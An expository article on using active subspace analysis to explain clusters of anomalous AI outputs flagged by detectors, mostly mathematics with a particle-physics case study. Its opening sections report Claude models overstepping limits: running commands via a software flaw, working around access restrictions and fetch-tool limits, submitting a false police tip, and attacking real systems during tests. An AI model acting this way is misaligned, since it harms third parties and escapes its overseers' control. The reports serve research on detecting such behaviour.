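# Active subspaces as a tool for explaining clusters of anomalous AI outputs

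## What is there to explain when a group of AI outputs is flagged?

Active subspace analysis is a method for finding the few directions along which a function of many variables changes most. An anomaly detector is a function, usually a learned one, that scores how much a new example differs from a set of normal ones. Applied to a detector, the method finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the score, and the hope is that these directions describe what the flagged examples have in common. The examples here are outputs of AI systems, such as replies to users, lines of generated text, or actions on a website.

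Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives a recent example of such a description written by people. It describes unintended actions that Claude, the company's AI model, took during testing and internal use. The actions fall into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

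Most of these actions share a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence", although the sites, tools and commands differ. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". One case that became public the same week fits this description poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, and Fortune's account mentions no restriction that stood in its way. The word "persistence" also does not explain why Claude behaves in these ways.

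People can sort a small group of flagged outputs by reading them, but some groups are much larger. In an Anthropic scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, the first stage passed 9.2 million on to Claude for review. That scan looked for signs its designers knew in advance, such as public IP addresses. An anomaly detector is meant for the harder case where nobody knows what to look for, and it gives outputs high scores without describing what makes them unusual.

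### Outputs as points

A detector works on numbers, so each output must first become a list of numbers. One common way to do this is with an embedding, which uses a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) turns each line it uses from Dante's *Divine Comedy* into a list of 384 numbers. Each list is a point in a space of 384 dimensions, called the *representation space*, where distance and direction work much as they do on a map. A direction in this space specifies how much each of the 384 numbers changes relative to the others.

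The other common choice is the model's *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. An embedding of a reply depends only on the text of the reply, whereas the activations behind it also depend on the prompt and on whatever the model computed from the prompt, including information that does not appear in the reply. Researchers can also change activations. In *steering*, they add a vector (a step in some chosen direction) to the activations while the model is running and observe how its behaviour changes. Steering has also been used outside research. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes an Anthropic document that named steering vectors among the ways of limiting Claude Fable 5's usefulness for some AI development work. Anthropic later reversed the decision to limit the model in this way.

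One more piece of mathematics is necessary. Let f be any function that takes a point x in representation space and returns a single number. Its *gradient* at x, written ∇f(x), is the list of rates at which f changes when each coordinate changes alone. For a small step v,

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · v,

where the dot means: multiply matching coordinates and add up the products. Suppose the space had only two coordinates and the gradient at some point were (3, 0.1). A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate would then raise f by 0.3, and the same step along the second would raise it by only 0.01. A short step in the direction (0.1, −3) would leave f where it was. So at any one point there is a single direction of steepest change, and f is flat, for small steps, in every direction at right angles to it. At another point the steepest direction may be a different one, which is why active subspace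 analysis combines the gradients from many points into one gradient matrix.

### How a detector compares two sets

SPARKER, the detector developed by Grosso and colleagues, compares two collections of points. The *reference set* holds outputs assumed to be normal. The *inspected set* may contain anomalies, in an unknown proportion called the anomaly fraction, λ. In the Dante experiment, the anomalies were lines that a language model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, had produced on request. The researchers mixed them into samples of 1,000 lines, with λ ranging from 2 to 20 per cent. The difficulty of the task depends on λ and on *separability*, which is how accurately a classifier could tell anomalous points from normal ones if it were trained on correct labels.

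During training the detector adjusts its score f to make a certain total as small as possible. Each reference point adds e^f − 1 to the total, with a weight that evens out the sizes of the two sets, and each inspected point subtracts f. Take a small region where the reference set has density n₀ and the inspected set has density n₁. The region's share of the total is

n₀(e^f − 1) − n₁f,

and this is smallest where n₀e^f = n₁, that is, where f = log(n₁/n₀). The ideal score is therefore the *log density ratio*. It is zero wherever the two sets balance, it is about 0.7 where the inspected set is twice as dense, and it is negative where the inspected set is thin. What it measures is excess. A bizarre output that is just as common in the reference set gets a score of zero.

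A real detector only approximates this ideal because it learns from finite samples, and some of the bumps it finds are due to chance. To account for chance, Grosso and colleagues run the whole procedure many times on samples without anomalies and compare the result for the inspected set with the spread of those results. This comparison tests the inspected set as a whole. The scores of individual points show where in the space the excess lies, and the high-scoring points form the *flagged cluster*.

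Other detectors use distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests many scores computed from language models' activations. One of the simplest measures how far a new example's activations lie from the mean of the activations on trusted examples, taking their spread into account. Distance works well for finding a single odd output, such as a reply in the wrong language, but poorly for finding a *collective anomaly*, in which each output looks ordinary and only the number of such outputs is unusual.

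OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a collective anomaly that thousands of people could have seen without noticing. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, but after the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

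If the number of goblin replies rose in the same proportion as the word, there were 2.75 times as many as before, and an ideal detector with the older replies as its reference set would give each of them a score of log 2.75, or about 1. The same reply would have scored zero if the habit had not spread. About 36 per cent of the goblin replies would have appeared anyway, and examining a single reply can't show whether it is one of these or part of the increase. A flagged cluster of this kind therefore includes normal outputs, and an explanation has to account for the growth of the group.

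### Three meanings of "in common"

Someone who asks what the flagged outputs have in common may want to know what distinguishes them from normal outputs, what made the detector flag them, or what in the model produced them. These questions can have different answers, but they are easy to confuse because in simple cases one answer covers all three.

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers customers' messages. The company uses embeddings to compare this week's 10,000 replies with 10,000 from last month, and a detector flags a cluster of 500 that all open with "Thank you for your patience". Only 100 of last month's replies opened that way. The phrase is now five times as common, so it distinguishes the cluster from normal outputs, and anyone can confirm this by counting.

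Now suppose that the flagged replies share a stock opening phrase that barely affects the embedding. They are also short, which does affect the embedding, and the detector has learned to give short replies a high score. Deleting the phrase from a flagged reply leaves the score almost unchanged, but keeping the phrase and padding the reply to ordinary length lowers it. The detector flagged the cluster because its replies are short, which is also a real difference between the sets, though not the one a human reader would name.

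Finally, suppose an update has made the model react to signs of annoyance in the customer's message, and this reaction causes both the thanks and the brevity. We can test this by rewriting a customer's message in a neutral tone and running the model again. If the explanation is right, the thanks will disappear and the reply will get longer. The annoyance is present in the messages and in the model's activations but may not appear in the text of the replies, so even a careful study of the replies alone could miss it.

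Part of this distinction is already standard in research on anomaly detection. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) separates what users mean by an anomaly, what the detector can capture, and what the explanation gives as the reason. In its example of credit-card fraud, the bank wants to catch people who obtain money or goods by unethical means. Its detector may catch only unusually high payments and payments in new places, and the explanation for a flagged payment may be that it happened at midnight. The survey also separates methods that explain a detector from methods that explain the data when no detector is available. This is close to the difference between asking why the detector flagged a cluster and asking how the cluster differs from the rest. The origin of the data understandably gets less attention, since a bank cannot repeat a fraud with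 one circumstance changed, but researchers can rerun an AI model with such a change.

The gap between what a detector uses and what its users care about has appeared in practice. Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The detector was meant to flag faulty reasoning. In the original data, every normal example contained Alice's name, so a detector could do very well just by checking for it. The researchers then used sixteen names for each role and tested the detector on names absent from its training data. With the distance score on Mistral 7B, one of the models, detection was no better than before, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition. Some of the earlier success had evidently come from the name. The name did trigger the faulty rule inside the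 model, but a detector that responds to the name would flag a prompt containing Bob's name even if the model had reasoned correctly about it.

In the goblin affair the three answers differ. The outputs shared creature words, and a later search added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, though most uses of "frog" proved legitimate. The words were noticed after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included. The cause lay in how OpenAI had trained its models for a selectable "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that favoured creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblins, nearly eighty times the rate elsewhere. The habit also spread to replies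 without the Nerdy prompt. Because the reward is part of the model's training and not its activations, even a perfect account of what inside the model produces the words would leave the reward out.

A model's stated reason for an output is unreliable evidence of the cause, and is itself an output that needs explaining along with the others. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests, apparently because they believed that the systems were simulated. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points within the transcripts, sometimes with the evidence edited, and had analysed their activations. In one model, clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference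 to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

These cases involve two different functions. The detector takes a point in representation space and returns a score. The model takes a prompt and returns a reply, and a chosen measure of its behavior, such as the probability that the reply will open with thanks, is a function of its activations. Both functions have gradients, so each has directions along which it changes most. In the example of the polite assistant, the detector's direction would correspond to brevity and the model's to the customer's annoyance. If the representation space consists of embeddings of the replies, it might have no direction for annoyance. If the detector works on the activations instead, both sets of directions lie in the same space, and researchers can measure the mismatch between them. They can also steer the model along the detector's direction. If this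 doesn't change how often replies open with thanks, the model was probably not using that direction to produce the thanks.

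## What is an active subspace and how is it computed?

The obvious way to combine the gradients from many points is to average them, but this fails even for some very simple functions. Take f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The gradient is

∇f = (2(x₁ + x₂), 2(x₁ + x₂)).

The gradient points in the direction (1, 1) where x₁ + x₂ is positive and in the opposite direction where the sum is negative. These cancel, so the average gradient is (0, 0), just as it would be for a constant function. Squaring the slopes before averaging them avoids this problem because rising and falling slopes then both add to the average.

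### The gradient matrix

Active subspace analysis does this squaring for all directions at once. At each point we multiply the gradient, written as a column, by the same gradient written as a row. If there are d coordinates, the product is a d × d matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate of change along coordinate i times the rate of change along coordinate j. Averaging these matrices over the points gives the *gradient matrix*

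C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

where ᵀ turns a column into a row and E stands for the average over the distribution of the points. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, built the theory of the method on this matrix.

In the example, the product at each point is 4(x₁ + x₂)² times J, the 2 × 2 matrix of ones. The average of (x₁ + x₂)² is 2/3, since each input has a mean square of 1/3 and the cross term averages to zero. So C = (8/3)J.

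An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it stretches. J takes (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (1, −1) to (0, 0). The eigenvectors of C are therefore the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 16/3 and 0. This means f changes along the first diagonal and is flat along the second, which the average gradient did not show.

The eigenvalues have a simple meaning. Let w be a vector of length 1. The slope of f along w is ∇f · w, and its square can be rewritten as wᵀ∇f ∇fᵀw. Averaging over the points gives

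E[(∇f · w)²] = wᵀCw.

If w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, then Cw = μw, and the right-hand side is μwᵀw = μ. (We use μ instead of the usual λ because λ already stands for the anomaly fraction.) So each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of f along its eigenvector. We can check this in the example, where the slope along the first diagonal is 2√2(x₁ + x₂). Its square, 8(x₁ + x₂)², averages to 8 × 2/3 = 16/3.

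The first eigenvector is the direction in which f has the largest mean squared slope. Each later eigenvector has the largest mean squared slope among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the gradient. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) notes that an eigenvalue is exactly zero only if f is constant along the corresponding eigenvector.

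Now suppose the first r eigenvalues are large and the rest are small. The *active subspace* is the space that the first r eigenvectors span. A point has only r coordinates in this subspace, each a weighted sum of its original coordinates. In the example, r is 1 and the single coordinate is (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

The main advantage of active subspaces over methods that rank coordinates one at a time is that they can identify weighted sums of coordinates. Constantine and colleagues illustrate this with exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Standard sensitivity measures correctly rank x₁ above x₂, but they do not show that the function depends only on the sum 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. A function that depends on its inputs only through one or a few weighted sums is called a *ridge function*. If there is only one sum, a single non-zero gradient gives its direction. Identifying weighted sums is even more useful for embeddings, because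 their individual coordinates usually mean nothing to a reader.

Some researchers subtract the mean gradient from every gradient before forming the matrix. This centred matrix is the covariance matrix of the gradients, and it captures only how the gradient varies from point to point. Centring makes no difference for (x₁ + x₂)², whose mean gradient is zero. For a linear function such as f = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the direction can be recovered from the uncentred matrix, but the centred matrix is zero.

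### The cost of dropping directions

How much do we lose by keeping r numbers instead of d? Let F(x) be the average of f over all the points that have the same r active coordinates as x. This is the best prediction of f, in mean squared error, that uses only those coordinates. Constantine and colleagues prove that

E[(f − F)²] ≤ K(μᵣ₊₁ + … + μ_d),

where K depends only on the distribution of the inputs. The reasoning is short. Once we fix the active coordinates, f can vary only along the discarded directions. A standard result, the Poincaré inequality, limits the variance of a function to a constant times its mean squared slope, and the mean squared slope over the discarded directions is the sum of their eigenvalues.

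In the first example the discarded eigenvalue is zero, so nothing is lost. Suppose we add a weak dependence on the other diagonal:

f = (x₁ + x₂)² + 0.2(x₁ − x₂).

The eigenvalues become 16/3 and 0.08. If we keep only the first direction, the best prediction is (x₁ + x₂)², and the mean squared error is 0.04 × 2/3, or about 0.027, which is a third of the discarded eigenvalue. This error is about 4 per cent of the variance of f, although the discarded eigenvalue is only 1.5 per cent of the total. An eigenvalue's share of the total is a share of squared slope, which readers can easily mistake for a share of variance.

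The gap between the two can be far wider. For example, the function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) is a straight slope with a tiny, rapid ripple across it. The ripple never moves the function by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, and its mean squared slope is about 50, compared with 1 along x₁. The first eigenvector therefore points along x₂, and x₁, which accounts for nearly all the variation, comes second. This is consistent with the bound, which guarantees that directions with small eigenvalues matter little, but not that directions with large ones matter much. A detector learned from a finite sample could well have small, steep bumps in its score, and its leading direction would then describe the bumps.

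In *Active-subspace learning reveals dominant parameter directions in nuclear observables*, Plies, Companys Franzke and Schwenk (2026) studied how the calculated energy of an oxygen-16 nucleus depends on 17 adjustable constants in the theory of nuclear forces. The first eigenvalue accounts for 99.8 per cent of the total. A statistical model that used only the corresponding combination of constants predicted the energy with a root-mean-square error of 0.58 MeV, less than 1 per cent of the average energy of about 76 MeV. One direction therefore summarises the energy very well, but adding the other 16, which account for only 0.2 per cent of the squared slope, reduced the error more than tenfold, to 0.04 MeV. The most influential constants were largely the same whether measured by squared slope or by variance, but two others ranked notably higher on the variance measure.

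### How many directions to keep

The usual advice is to list the eigenvalues in descending order and keep the eigenvectors that come before the largest gap. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, explain that the error in an estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. If the eigenvalues were 10, 9, 1 and 0.9, the first two eigenvectors would span a well-determined plane, but the first eigenvector alone would be poorly determined, and a slightly different sample could rotate it a long way within that plane. It would therefore be safe to interpret the plane, but anyone who put the first direction into words would be describing something partly arbitrary.

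A common rule in other methods is instead to keep enough directions to reach a fixed share of the total, such as 90 per cent, but that cutoff can fall between two nearly equal eigenvalues.

There may be no gap between the eigenvalues. For f = x₁² + x₂² with the same inputs, the gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), C is 4/3 times the identity matrix, and both eigenvalues are 4/3. This function depends only on the distance from the centre, which no straight direction can describe. Researchers have extended the method to such cases. A glossary entry in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a "deep" version that replaces the weighted sums with a learned nonlinear function of the inputs. This version is more flexible but harder to interpret, because a curved coordinate no longer corresponds to one direction in the space.

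Two functions on the same space are also easy to compare when each has a dominant first direction. Plies and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for different nuclear quantities. The directions for the energies of different oxygen isotopes were less than 10 degrees apart, while those for energies and radii were 10 to 20 degrees apart, so energies and radii depend on somewhat different combinations of the constants.

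### Comparison with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best-known method for finding important directions in data. It uses the covariance matrix of the points, whose leading eigenvector is the direction in which the points are most spread out. In the example, the inputs fill a square evenly. Each has variance 1/3 and they are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is 1/3 times the identity and the variance is the same in every direction. PCA would give the same result if the function were (x₁ − x₂)², whose active subspace is the other diagonal, because PCA doesn't use the function.

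Even when PCA finds a preferred direction, that direction may be irrelevant to the detector. Suppose the polite assistant's customers write about deliveries or refunds. The replies would probably differ most by subject, so the leading principal component of their embeddings would separate the two subjects. If the detector's score depends on brevity, this component would not explain why the detector flagged the cluster.

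Active subspace analysis is PCA applied to the gradients instead of the points (without centring, in the standard version). Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues (2021) describe it this way in *Model-independent detection of new physics signals using interpretable semi-supervised classifier tests*, where they apply it to a classifier trained to find unexpected particle collisions.

### The procedure

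The steps below are based on Constantine and Gleich's procedure, and the final check comes from *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis with active subspaces for a lithium ion battery* (Constantine and Doostan, 2016).

1. Put the coordinates on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Draw N points from the chosen distribution. The choice matters, because C is an average over these points. Constantine and Gleich suggest setting N to between 2 and 10 times k log d, where k is the number of eigenvalues to be examined.
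3. Compute the gradient of f at each point, or estimate it.
4. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the N matrices.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the average and sort them by eigenvalue.
6. Look for a gap that is too large to be a sampling accident, and keep the eigenvectors above it.
7. Plot f at each point against the point's coordinate along the first eigenvector.

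The plot in the last step takes little computation. For (x₁ + x₂)², the points fall exactly on a parabola. If they form a thick cloud, either f also varies in other directions or the estimated direction is wrong, and you can't tell which from the plot alone.

Most of the work in computing an active subspace usually goes into the gradients, and the matrix algebra is rarely the bottleneck. Constantine and Gleich wrote in 2014 that a laptop could compute all the eigenvectors for a function of a thousand variables in seconds, and the embeddings in the Dante experiment had only 384 dimensions.

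### Estimating gradients

If f is a neural network, the software used to train it can also compute exact gradients with respect to its inputs. With other functions, we may only be able to put in a point and read off a score. The direct way to estimate the gradient is then to change one coordinate at a time slightly and record how the score changes. In 384 dimensions, this takes 385 evaluations per gradient.

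A method that needs less computation fits one linear function to all the scores and uses its slope as the single important direction. Constantine and Doostan used this successfully on a battery simulation, but they warn that it fails on any function of the form (a · x)², such as (x₁ + x₂)², when the inputs are symmetric about zero. The best linear fit to (x₁ + x₂)² is flat for the same reason that its average gradient is zero. Any slope in the fit comes from chance variation in the sample and shrinks as more data is collected.

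Their remedy is to fit a quadratic function with gradient g at the origin and matrix of second derivatives H. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the gradient matrix of the fitted function is ggᵀ + H². This recovers the diagonal in the example. But a quadratic in 384 dimensions has 74,305 coefficients, and the fit needs more evaluations than that.

Local linear fits are a compromise. For each point x, we take its nearest neighbours (or, if we can evaluate f anywhere, new points close to x), fit a linear function to their scores, and use its slope as the gradient at x. Slopes with opposite signs at different points don't cancel, because we square them before averaging. *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces* (2019) traces this approach to a 2015 book by Constantine, and Plies and colleagues used nearest neighbours for their 17 constants. Having many dimensions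 is again a difficulty, because an ordinary linear fit in 384 dimensions needs at least 385 points, and in a sample of a few thousand texts the 385 nearest neighbours may not be close to x.

Local linear fits also work when the detector has no usable gradient. A detector built from decision trees sorts points into boxes and gives every point in a box the same score. Its gradient is zero inside each box and undefined at the edges, so the exact gradient matrix would contain nothing useful. A linear fit over a neighbourhood that crosses an edge still has a slope.

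It is less clear what that slope measures, and *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (Wycoff, 2023) shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a function on the interval [0, 1] jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, and we evaluate it at n evenly spaced points and join the dots. Every segment is flat except the one that crosses the jump, which has width 1/(n − 1) and slope n − 1. The mean squared slope is therefore (n − 1)²/(n − 1) = n − 1, which grows without limit as the points get closer together.

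When a function has a second variable, the number of sample points can change which variable ranks first. Wycoff added a smooth term, 6(x₂ − 0.5)², to a jump along x₁. The mean squared slope of the smooth term is 12 regardless of the number of points, but that of the jump keeps growing as points are added. With 30 random points or fewer, the analysis consistently ranked x₂ first, and with 40 or more it ranked x₁ first.

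Wycoff also shows that if the function depends on its inputs only through certain weighted sums, the local slopes stay within the subspace those sums define, even when the function has jumps, provided that we sample evenly around each point. For a detector made of trees, local fits can therefore find directions that affect the score. The order of those directions depends partly on the size of the neighbourhood, so the analysis is worth repeating with several sizes.

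### Dependence on units

Recording the first input in units ten times smaller, so that u = 10x₁, leaves the function the same but changes its formula to (u/10 + x₂)². The gradient now points along (0.1, 1) instead of (1, 1), and the non-zero eigenvalue drops from 5.33 to about 2.69. Someone who reads the eigenvector as a list of weights would conclude that x₂ is ten times as important as the first input.

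In this case the damage is easy to repair, because the weighted sum 0.1u + x₂ still equals x₁ + x₂, so a plot of f against it looks the same. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2017) gives the general rule for converting such a subspace from one set of units to another. But that rule applies to the eigenvector as a set of weights. If we use it as a step instead, as we do in steering, moving by (0.1, 1) in the new units changes x₁ by only 0.01 for every 1 that it changes x₂, whereas the original direction changed both inputs equally.

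When f varies in several directions, rescaling an input can change which direction ranks first. For f = 2x₁² + x₂², the eigenvalues are 16/3 along x₁ and 4/3 along x₂. Replacing x₁ with u divides the first eigenvalue by 100, to about 0.05, and leaves the second unchanged. The leading direction is now x₂, so keeping only one direction discards x₁, the input that causes most of the variation.

Plies and colleagues therefore first give every input a mean of zero and a variance of one. Constantine and Gleich give every input the same range, and Constantine and Doostan also remove correlations between inputs. When each input is divided by its standard deviation, the slope becomes the change in f for a typical change in that input. An input that hardly varies in the data then no longer gets a large weight just because f is steep along it.

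If the coordinates of embeddings or activations have different spreads, standardising them can change the directions found. This is easy to overlook because the coordinates all look like plain numbers, whereas the constants of nuclear physics have different physical units and clearly need rescaling. Neither raw nor standardised coordinates are correct in general, and a direction that appears under only one of them deserves less trust.

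### Origins and relatives

Constantine and Gleich trace the matrix to the statistician Samarov, who studied it in 1993 as one of several "average derivative functionals", and the term "active subspace" to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi on simulations of chemical reactions. Constantine, Dow and Wang supplied the error bounds in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2014, and Constantine's book followed in 2015. Their purpose was to save computing time. An engineer with a slow simulation and 100 inputs cannot explore every combination, but can explore one or two active directions thoroughly. When the method is used to explain an anomaly detector, the direction itself is the result, so errors that would hardly affect an engineer's predictions may matter a great deal.

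Statisticians had been working on a closely related problem called *sufficient dimension reduction*. They start from pairs of inputs x and responses y and look for a few weighted sums of x that contain all the information in x about y. The smallest subspace that defines such sums, when one exists, is the *central subspace*. If y is a ridge function of x plus random noise, the central subspace is usually the same as the active subspace of the ridge function. If f varies a little in every direction, the central subspace is the whole space, but an active subspace analysis can still rank the directions by how much f varies along them.

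*Sliced inverse regression*, introduced by Ker-Chau Li in 1991, estimates the central subspace without gradients. It standardises the inputs, sorts the points into slices by their value of y, averages the inputs in each slice, and finds the directions along which these averages differ most. With two slices, flagged and unflagged, it finds the direction from one group's average to the other's. This is a very simple comparison, and a more elaborate method ought to improve on it.

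Comparing the averages of the slices can miss directions that matter, however. Glaws and colleagues show that this method finds nothing in x₁x₂ when the inputs are symmetric about zero. The same argument applies to f = (x₁ + x₂)², because whenever x falls in a slice, −x does too, so every slice has an average of zero. A variant that compares the spread of the slices would detect the diagonal along which f varies. But if the inputs fill a square, it would also give some weight to the other diagonal, along which f is constant, because f is highest in two corners, where points have little room to spread sideways. Glaws and colleagues warn of such false directions when the distribution of the inputs lacks elliptical symmetry, and we have no reason to expect text embeddings to have it. The gradient matrix avoids both problems but requires a function whose gradient we can compute or estimate.

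In machine learning, the same matrix is called the *average gradient outer product*. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues propose in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) that the weights in each layer of a trained network come to resemble this matrix. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several more names for functions that have an active subspace, including "multi-index" and "multi-ridge".

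In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to judge whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it was right about 91 per cent of the time. The matrix's largest values corresponded to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, but replacing the eyes reduced it by 27 points, to slightly above chance. The matrix had correctly indicated that the network relied more on the eyes than on the lips.

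*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) later applied the approach to language models, using eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product as directions that represent concepts.

A detector's score only estimates the log density ratio, so it matters whether an inaccurate estimate can still give accurate directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that it sometimes can. They use kernel ridge regression, a standard way of learning smooth functions, to fit a polynomial that depends on a few weighted sums of d inputs. If the polynomial has degree 4 but its terms up to degree 2 involve every relevant direction, accurate prediction requires a number of examples that grows as d⁴, while recovering the subspace requires only slightly more than d². The proof assumes that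 the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, which is not true of embeddings. It also requires the low-degree terms to involve every relevant direction, which can't be checked in advance for an unknown anomaly.

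## How have active subspaces been used to describe a detected anomaly?

The most complete example comes from particle physics, in *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semisupervised Classifier Tests* (Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the 2021 paper mentioned above. The researchers trained a detector to find signs of a particle without giving it any examples. They then computed the detector's active subspace to see how the particle's collisions differed from ordinary ones.

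Physicists search for particle collisions that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, does not account for. A collision that produces a new particle usually looks like an ordinary one, so Kuusela (2024), in *Interpretability in Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests for Model-Independent Searches of New Physics*, distinguishes this search from outlier detection. Physicists are looking for a collective anomaly, like the goblin replies.

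The reference set consists of simulated collisions that follow the Standard Model. The inspected set is the experimental data, in which a fraction λ of the events may come from an unknown process. Let p_b be the density of normal events (physicists call them background) and p_s the density of anomalous ones (the signal). The density of the inspected set is then

q = (1 − λ)p_b + λp_s.

Physicists more often start from a guess about p_s. They simulate the particle they hope to find, train a classifier on labelled examples of it, and apply the classifier to the experimental data. This works well if the guess is right, but the classifier may miss a particle that behaves differently from the simulated one. Chakravarti and colleagues wanted a detector that doesn't require a guess about p_s.

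The detector is a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each event. The trees learn to tell the reference set from the inspected set, so the only label each event needs is which set it came from. The output h is the share of votes for the inspected set. If λ is zero, the two sets have the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than chance on new events.

### What the detector's gradient contains

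*Model-Independent Search using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests* (Chakravarti, 2023) points out that explaining such a detector shows what separates the inspected set from the reference set, whereas we want to know what separates anomalies from normal events. A short calculation relates the two.

Suppose that the two sets are equally large and the classifier is ideal. Then h = q/(q + p_b), and therefore

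log(h/(1 − h)) = log(q/p_b).

The expression on the left is the *logit* of h. The logit of an ideal classifier is therefore the log density ratio, which is the score SPARKER is trained to approximate. If the sets differ in size, the logit only shifts by a constant, which doesn't change the gradient.

Now let ψ = p_s/p_b, which is how much denser the anomalies are than the normal events at a given point. Dividing the formula for q by p_b gives q/p_b = 1 − λ + λψ, an equation that Chakravarti and colleagues use to estimate λ. The ideal score is f = log(1 − λ + λψ), and its gradient is

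∇f = λ∇ψ/(1 − λ + λψ).

Since ∇ψ = ψ∇log ψ, we can write this as

∇f = w ∇log ψ, where w = λψ/(1 − λ + λψ).

The vector ∇log ψ points in the direction in which anomalies become more common relative to normal events. An ideal classifier trained on correctly labelled anomalies would give the same gradient. The weight w = λp_s/q is the probability that an inspected event at a given point is anomalous. So at every point, the ideal detector's gradient has the direction we want, and only its length depends on λ.

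The lengths of the gradients matter when we average over points. At λ = 0.15, a point where anomalies are ten times as dense as normal events (ψ = 10) has weight 1.5/2.35, or about 0.64. Where the two are equally dense (ψ = 1), the weight is 0.15. The gradient matrix contains the squares of these weights, so the first point counts about 18 times as much as the second if ∇log ψ has the same length at both. The resulting directions are therefore mainly those that matter where anomalies are relatively common. A classifier trained on labelled anomalies would weight both points equally, so the eigenvectors of its gradient matrix could differ from the detector's even though the two gradients are parallel at every point.

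In one simple case, the weights do not affect the direction. Suppose that normal events follow a standard normal distribution and anomalies follow the same distribution shifted by a vector m. Then log ψ = m · x − |m|²/2, whose gradient is m everywhere. The gradient matrix is E[w²]mmᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along m, so an ideal detector would recover the direction of the shift exactly, however rare the anomalies were.

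With a real detector, this would become much harder as λ falls. At λ = 0.0035, the weight for ψ = 10 is only 0.034. The slope is about 19 times smaller than at λ = 0.15, and its square is about 350 times smaller. There is no reason to expect the random bumps in a learned score to shrink by the same amount, so at some point they will dominate the matrix.

With an estimate of λ, we could calculate w = 1 − (1 − λ)e^(−f) and divide each gradient by it to recover ∇log ψ. Chakravarti and colleagues estimate λ from the events that the detector ranks as most normal, because in a region with no anomalies the inspected set has 1 − λ times the density of the reference set. But dividing by w would also multiply any error in the gradient. If λ = 0.15, the error would be multiplied by nearly 7 where ψ = 1 and by nearly 60 where ψ = 0.1. The study does not make this correction.

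### From a forest to a few directions

The researchers split each set in half, train the forest on one half of each, and compute slopes on the other. They do this because a forest can partly memorise its training events, and its score near those events would then reflect the memorised labels. They average over the held-out events from both sets, which in their experience captured the shape of the score better than using one set alone.

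Chakravarti and colleagues next take the logit of the forest's output, h, which they found gave more stable slopes than h itself. If all the trees agree, h is 0 or 1 and the logit is infinite, so the researchers shift such values slightly. A shift of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, gives a logit of about −23 or 23, whereas the ideal score at λ = 0.15 never falls below log 0.85, or about −0.16. Even a few unanimous votes could therefore distort nearby slopes. The researchers acknowledge that a forest's votes are often poor estimates of probabilities. Correcting the votes with a standard method hardly changed the results of their detection tests, but that comparison did not cover the directions.

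A forest has no usable gradient, so the researchers estimate slopes with local linear fits around each held-out event, giving nearby events more weight.

They then divide each component of the slope by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the component is. A slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes 4, while a slope of 1 with a standard error of 1 stays at 1. The steeper slope counts for less because its estimate is less certain. Statisticians call this ratio a *t-statistic*, and Chakravarti's slides use this label for the average gradient.

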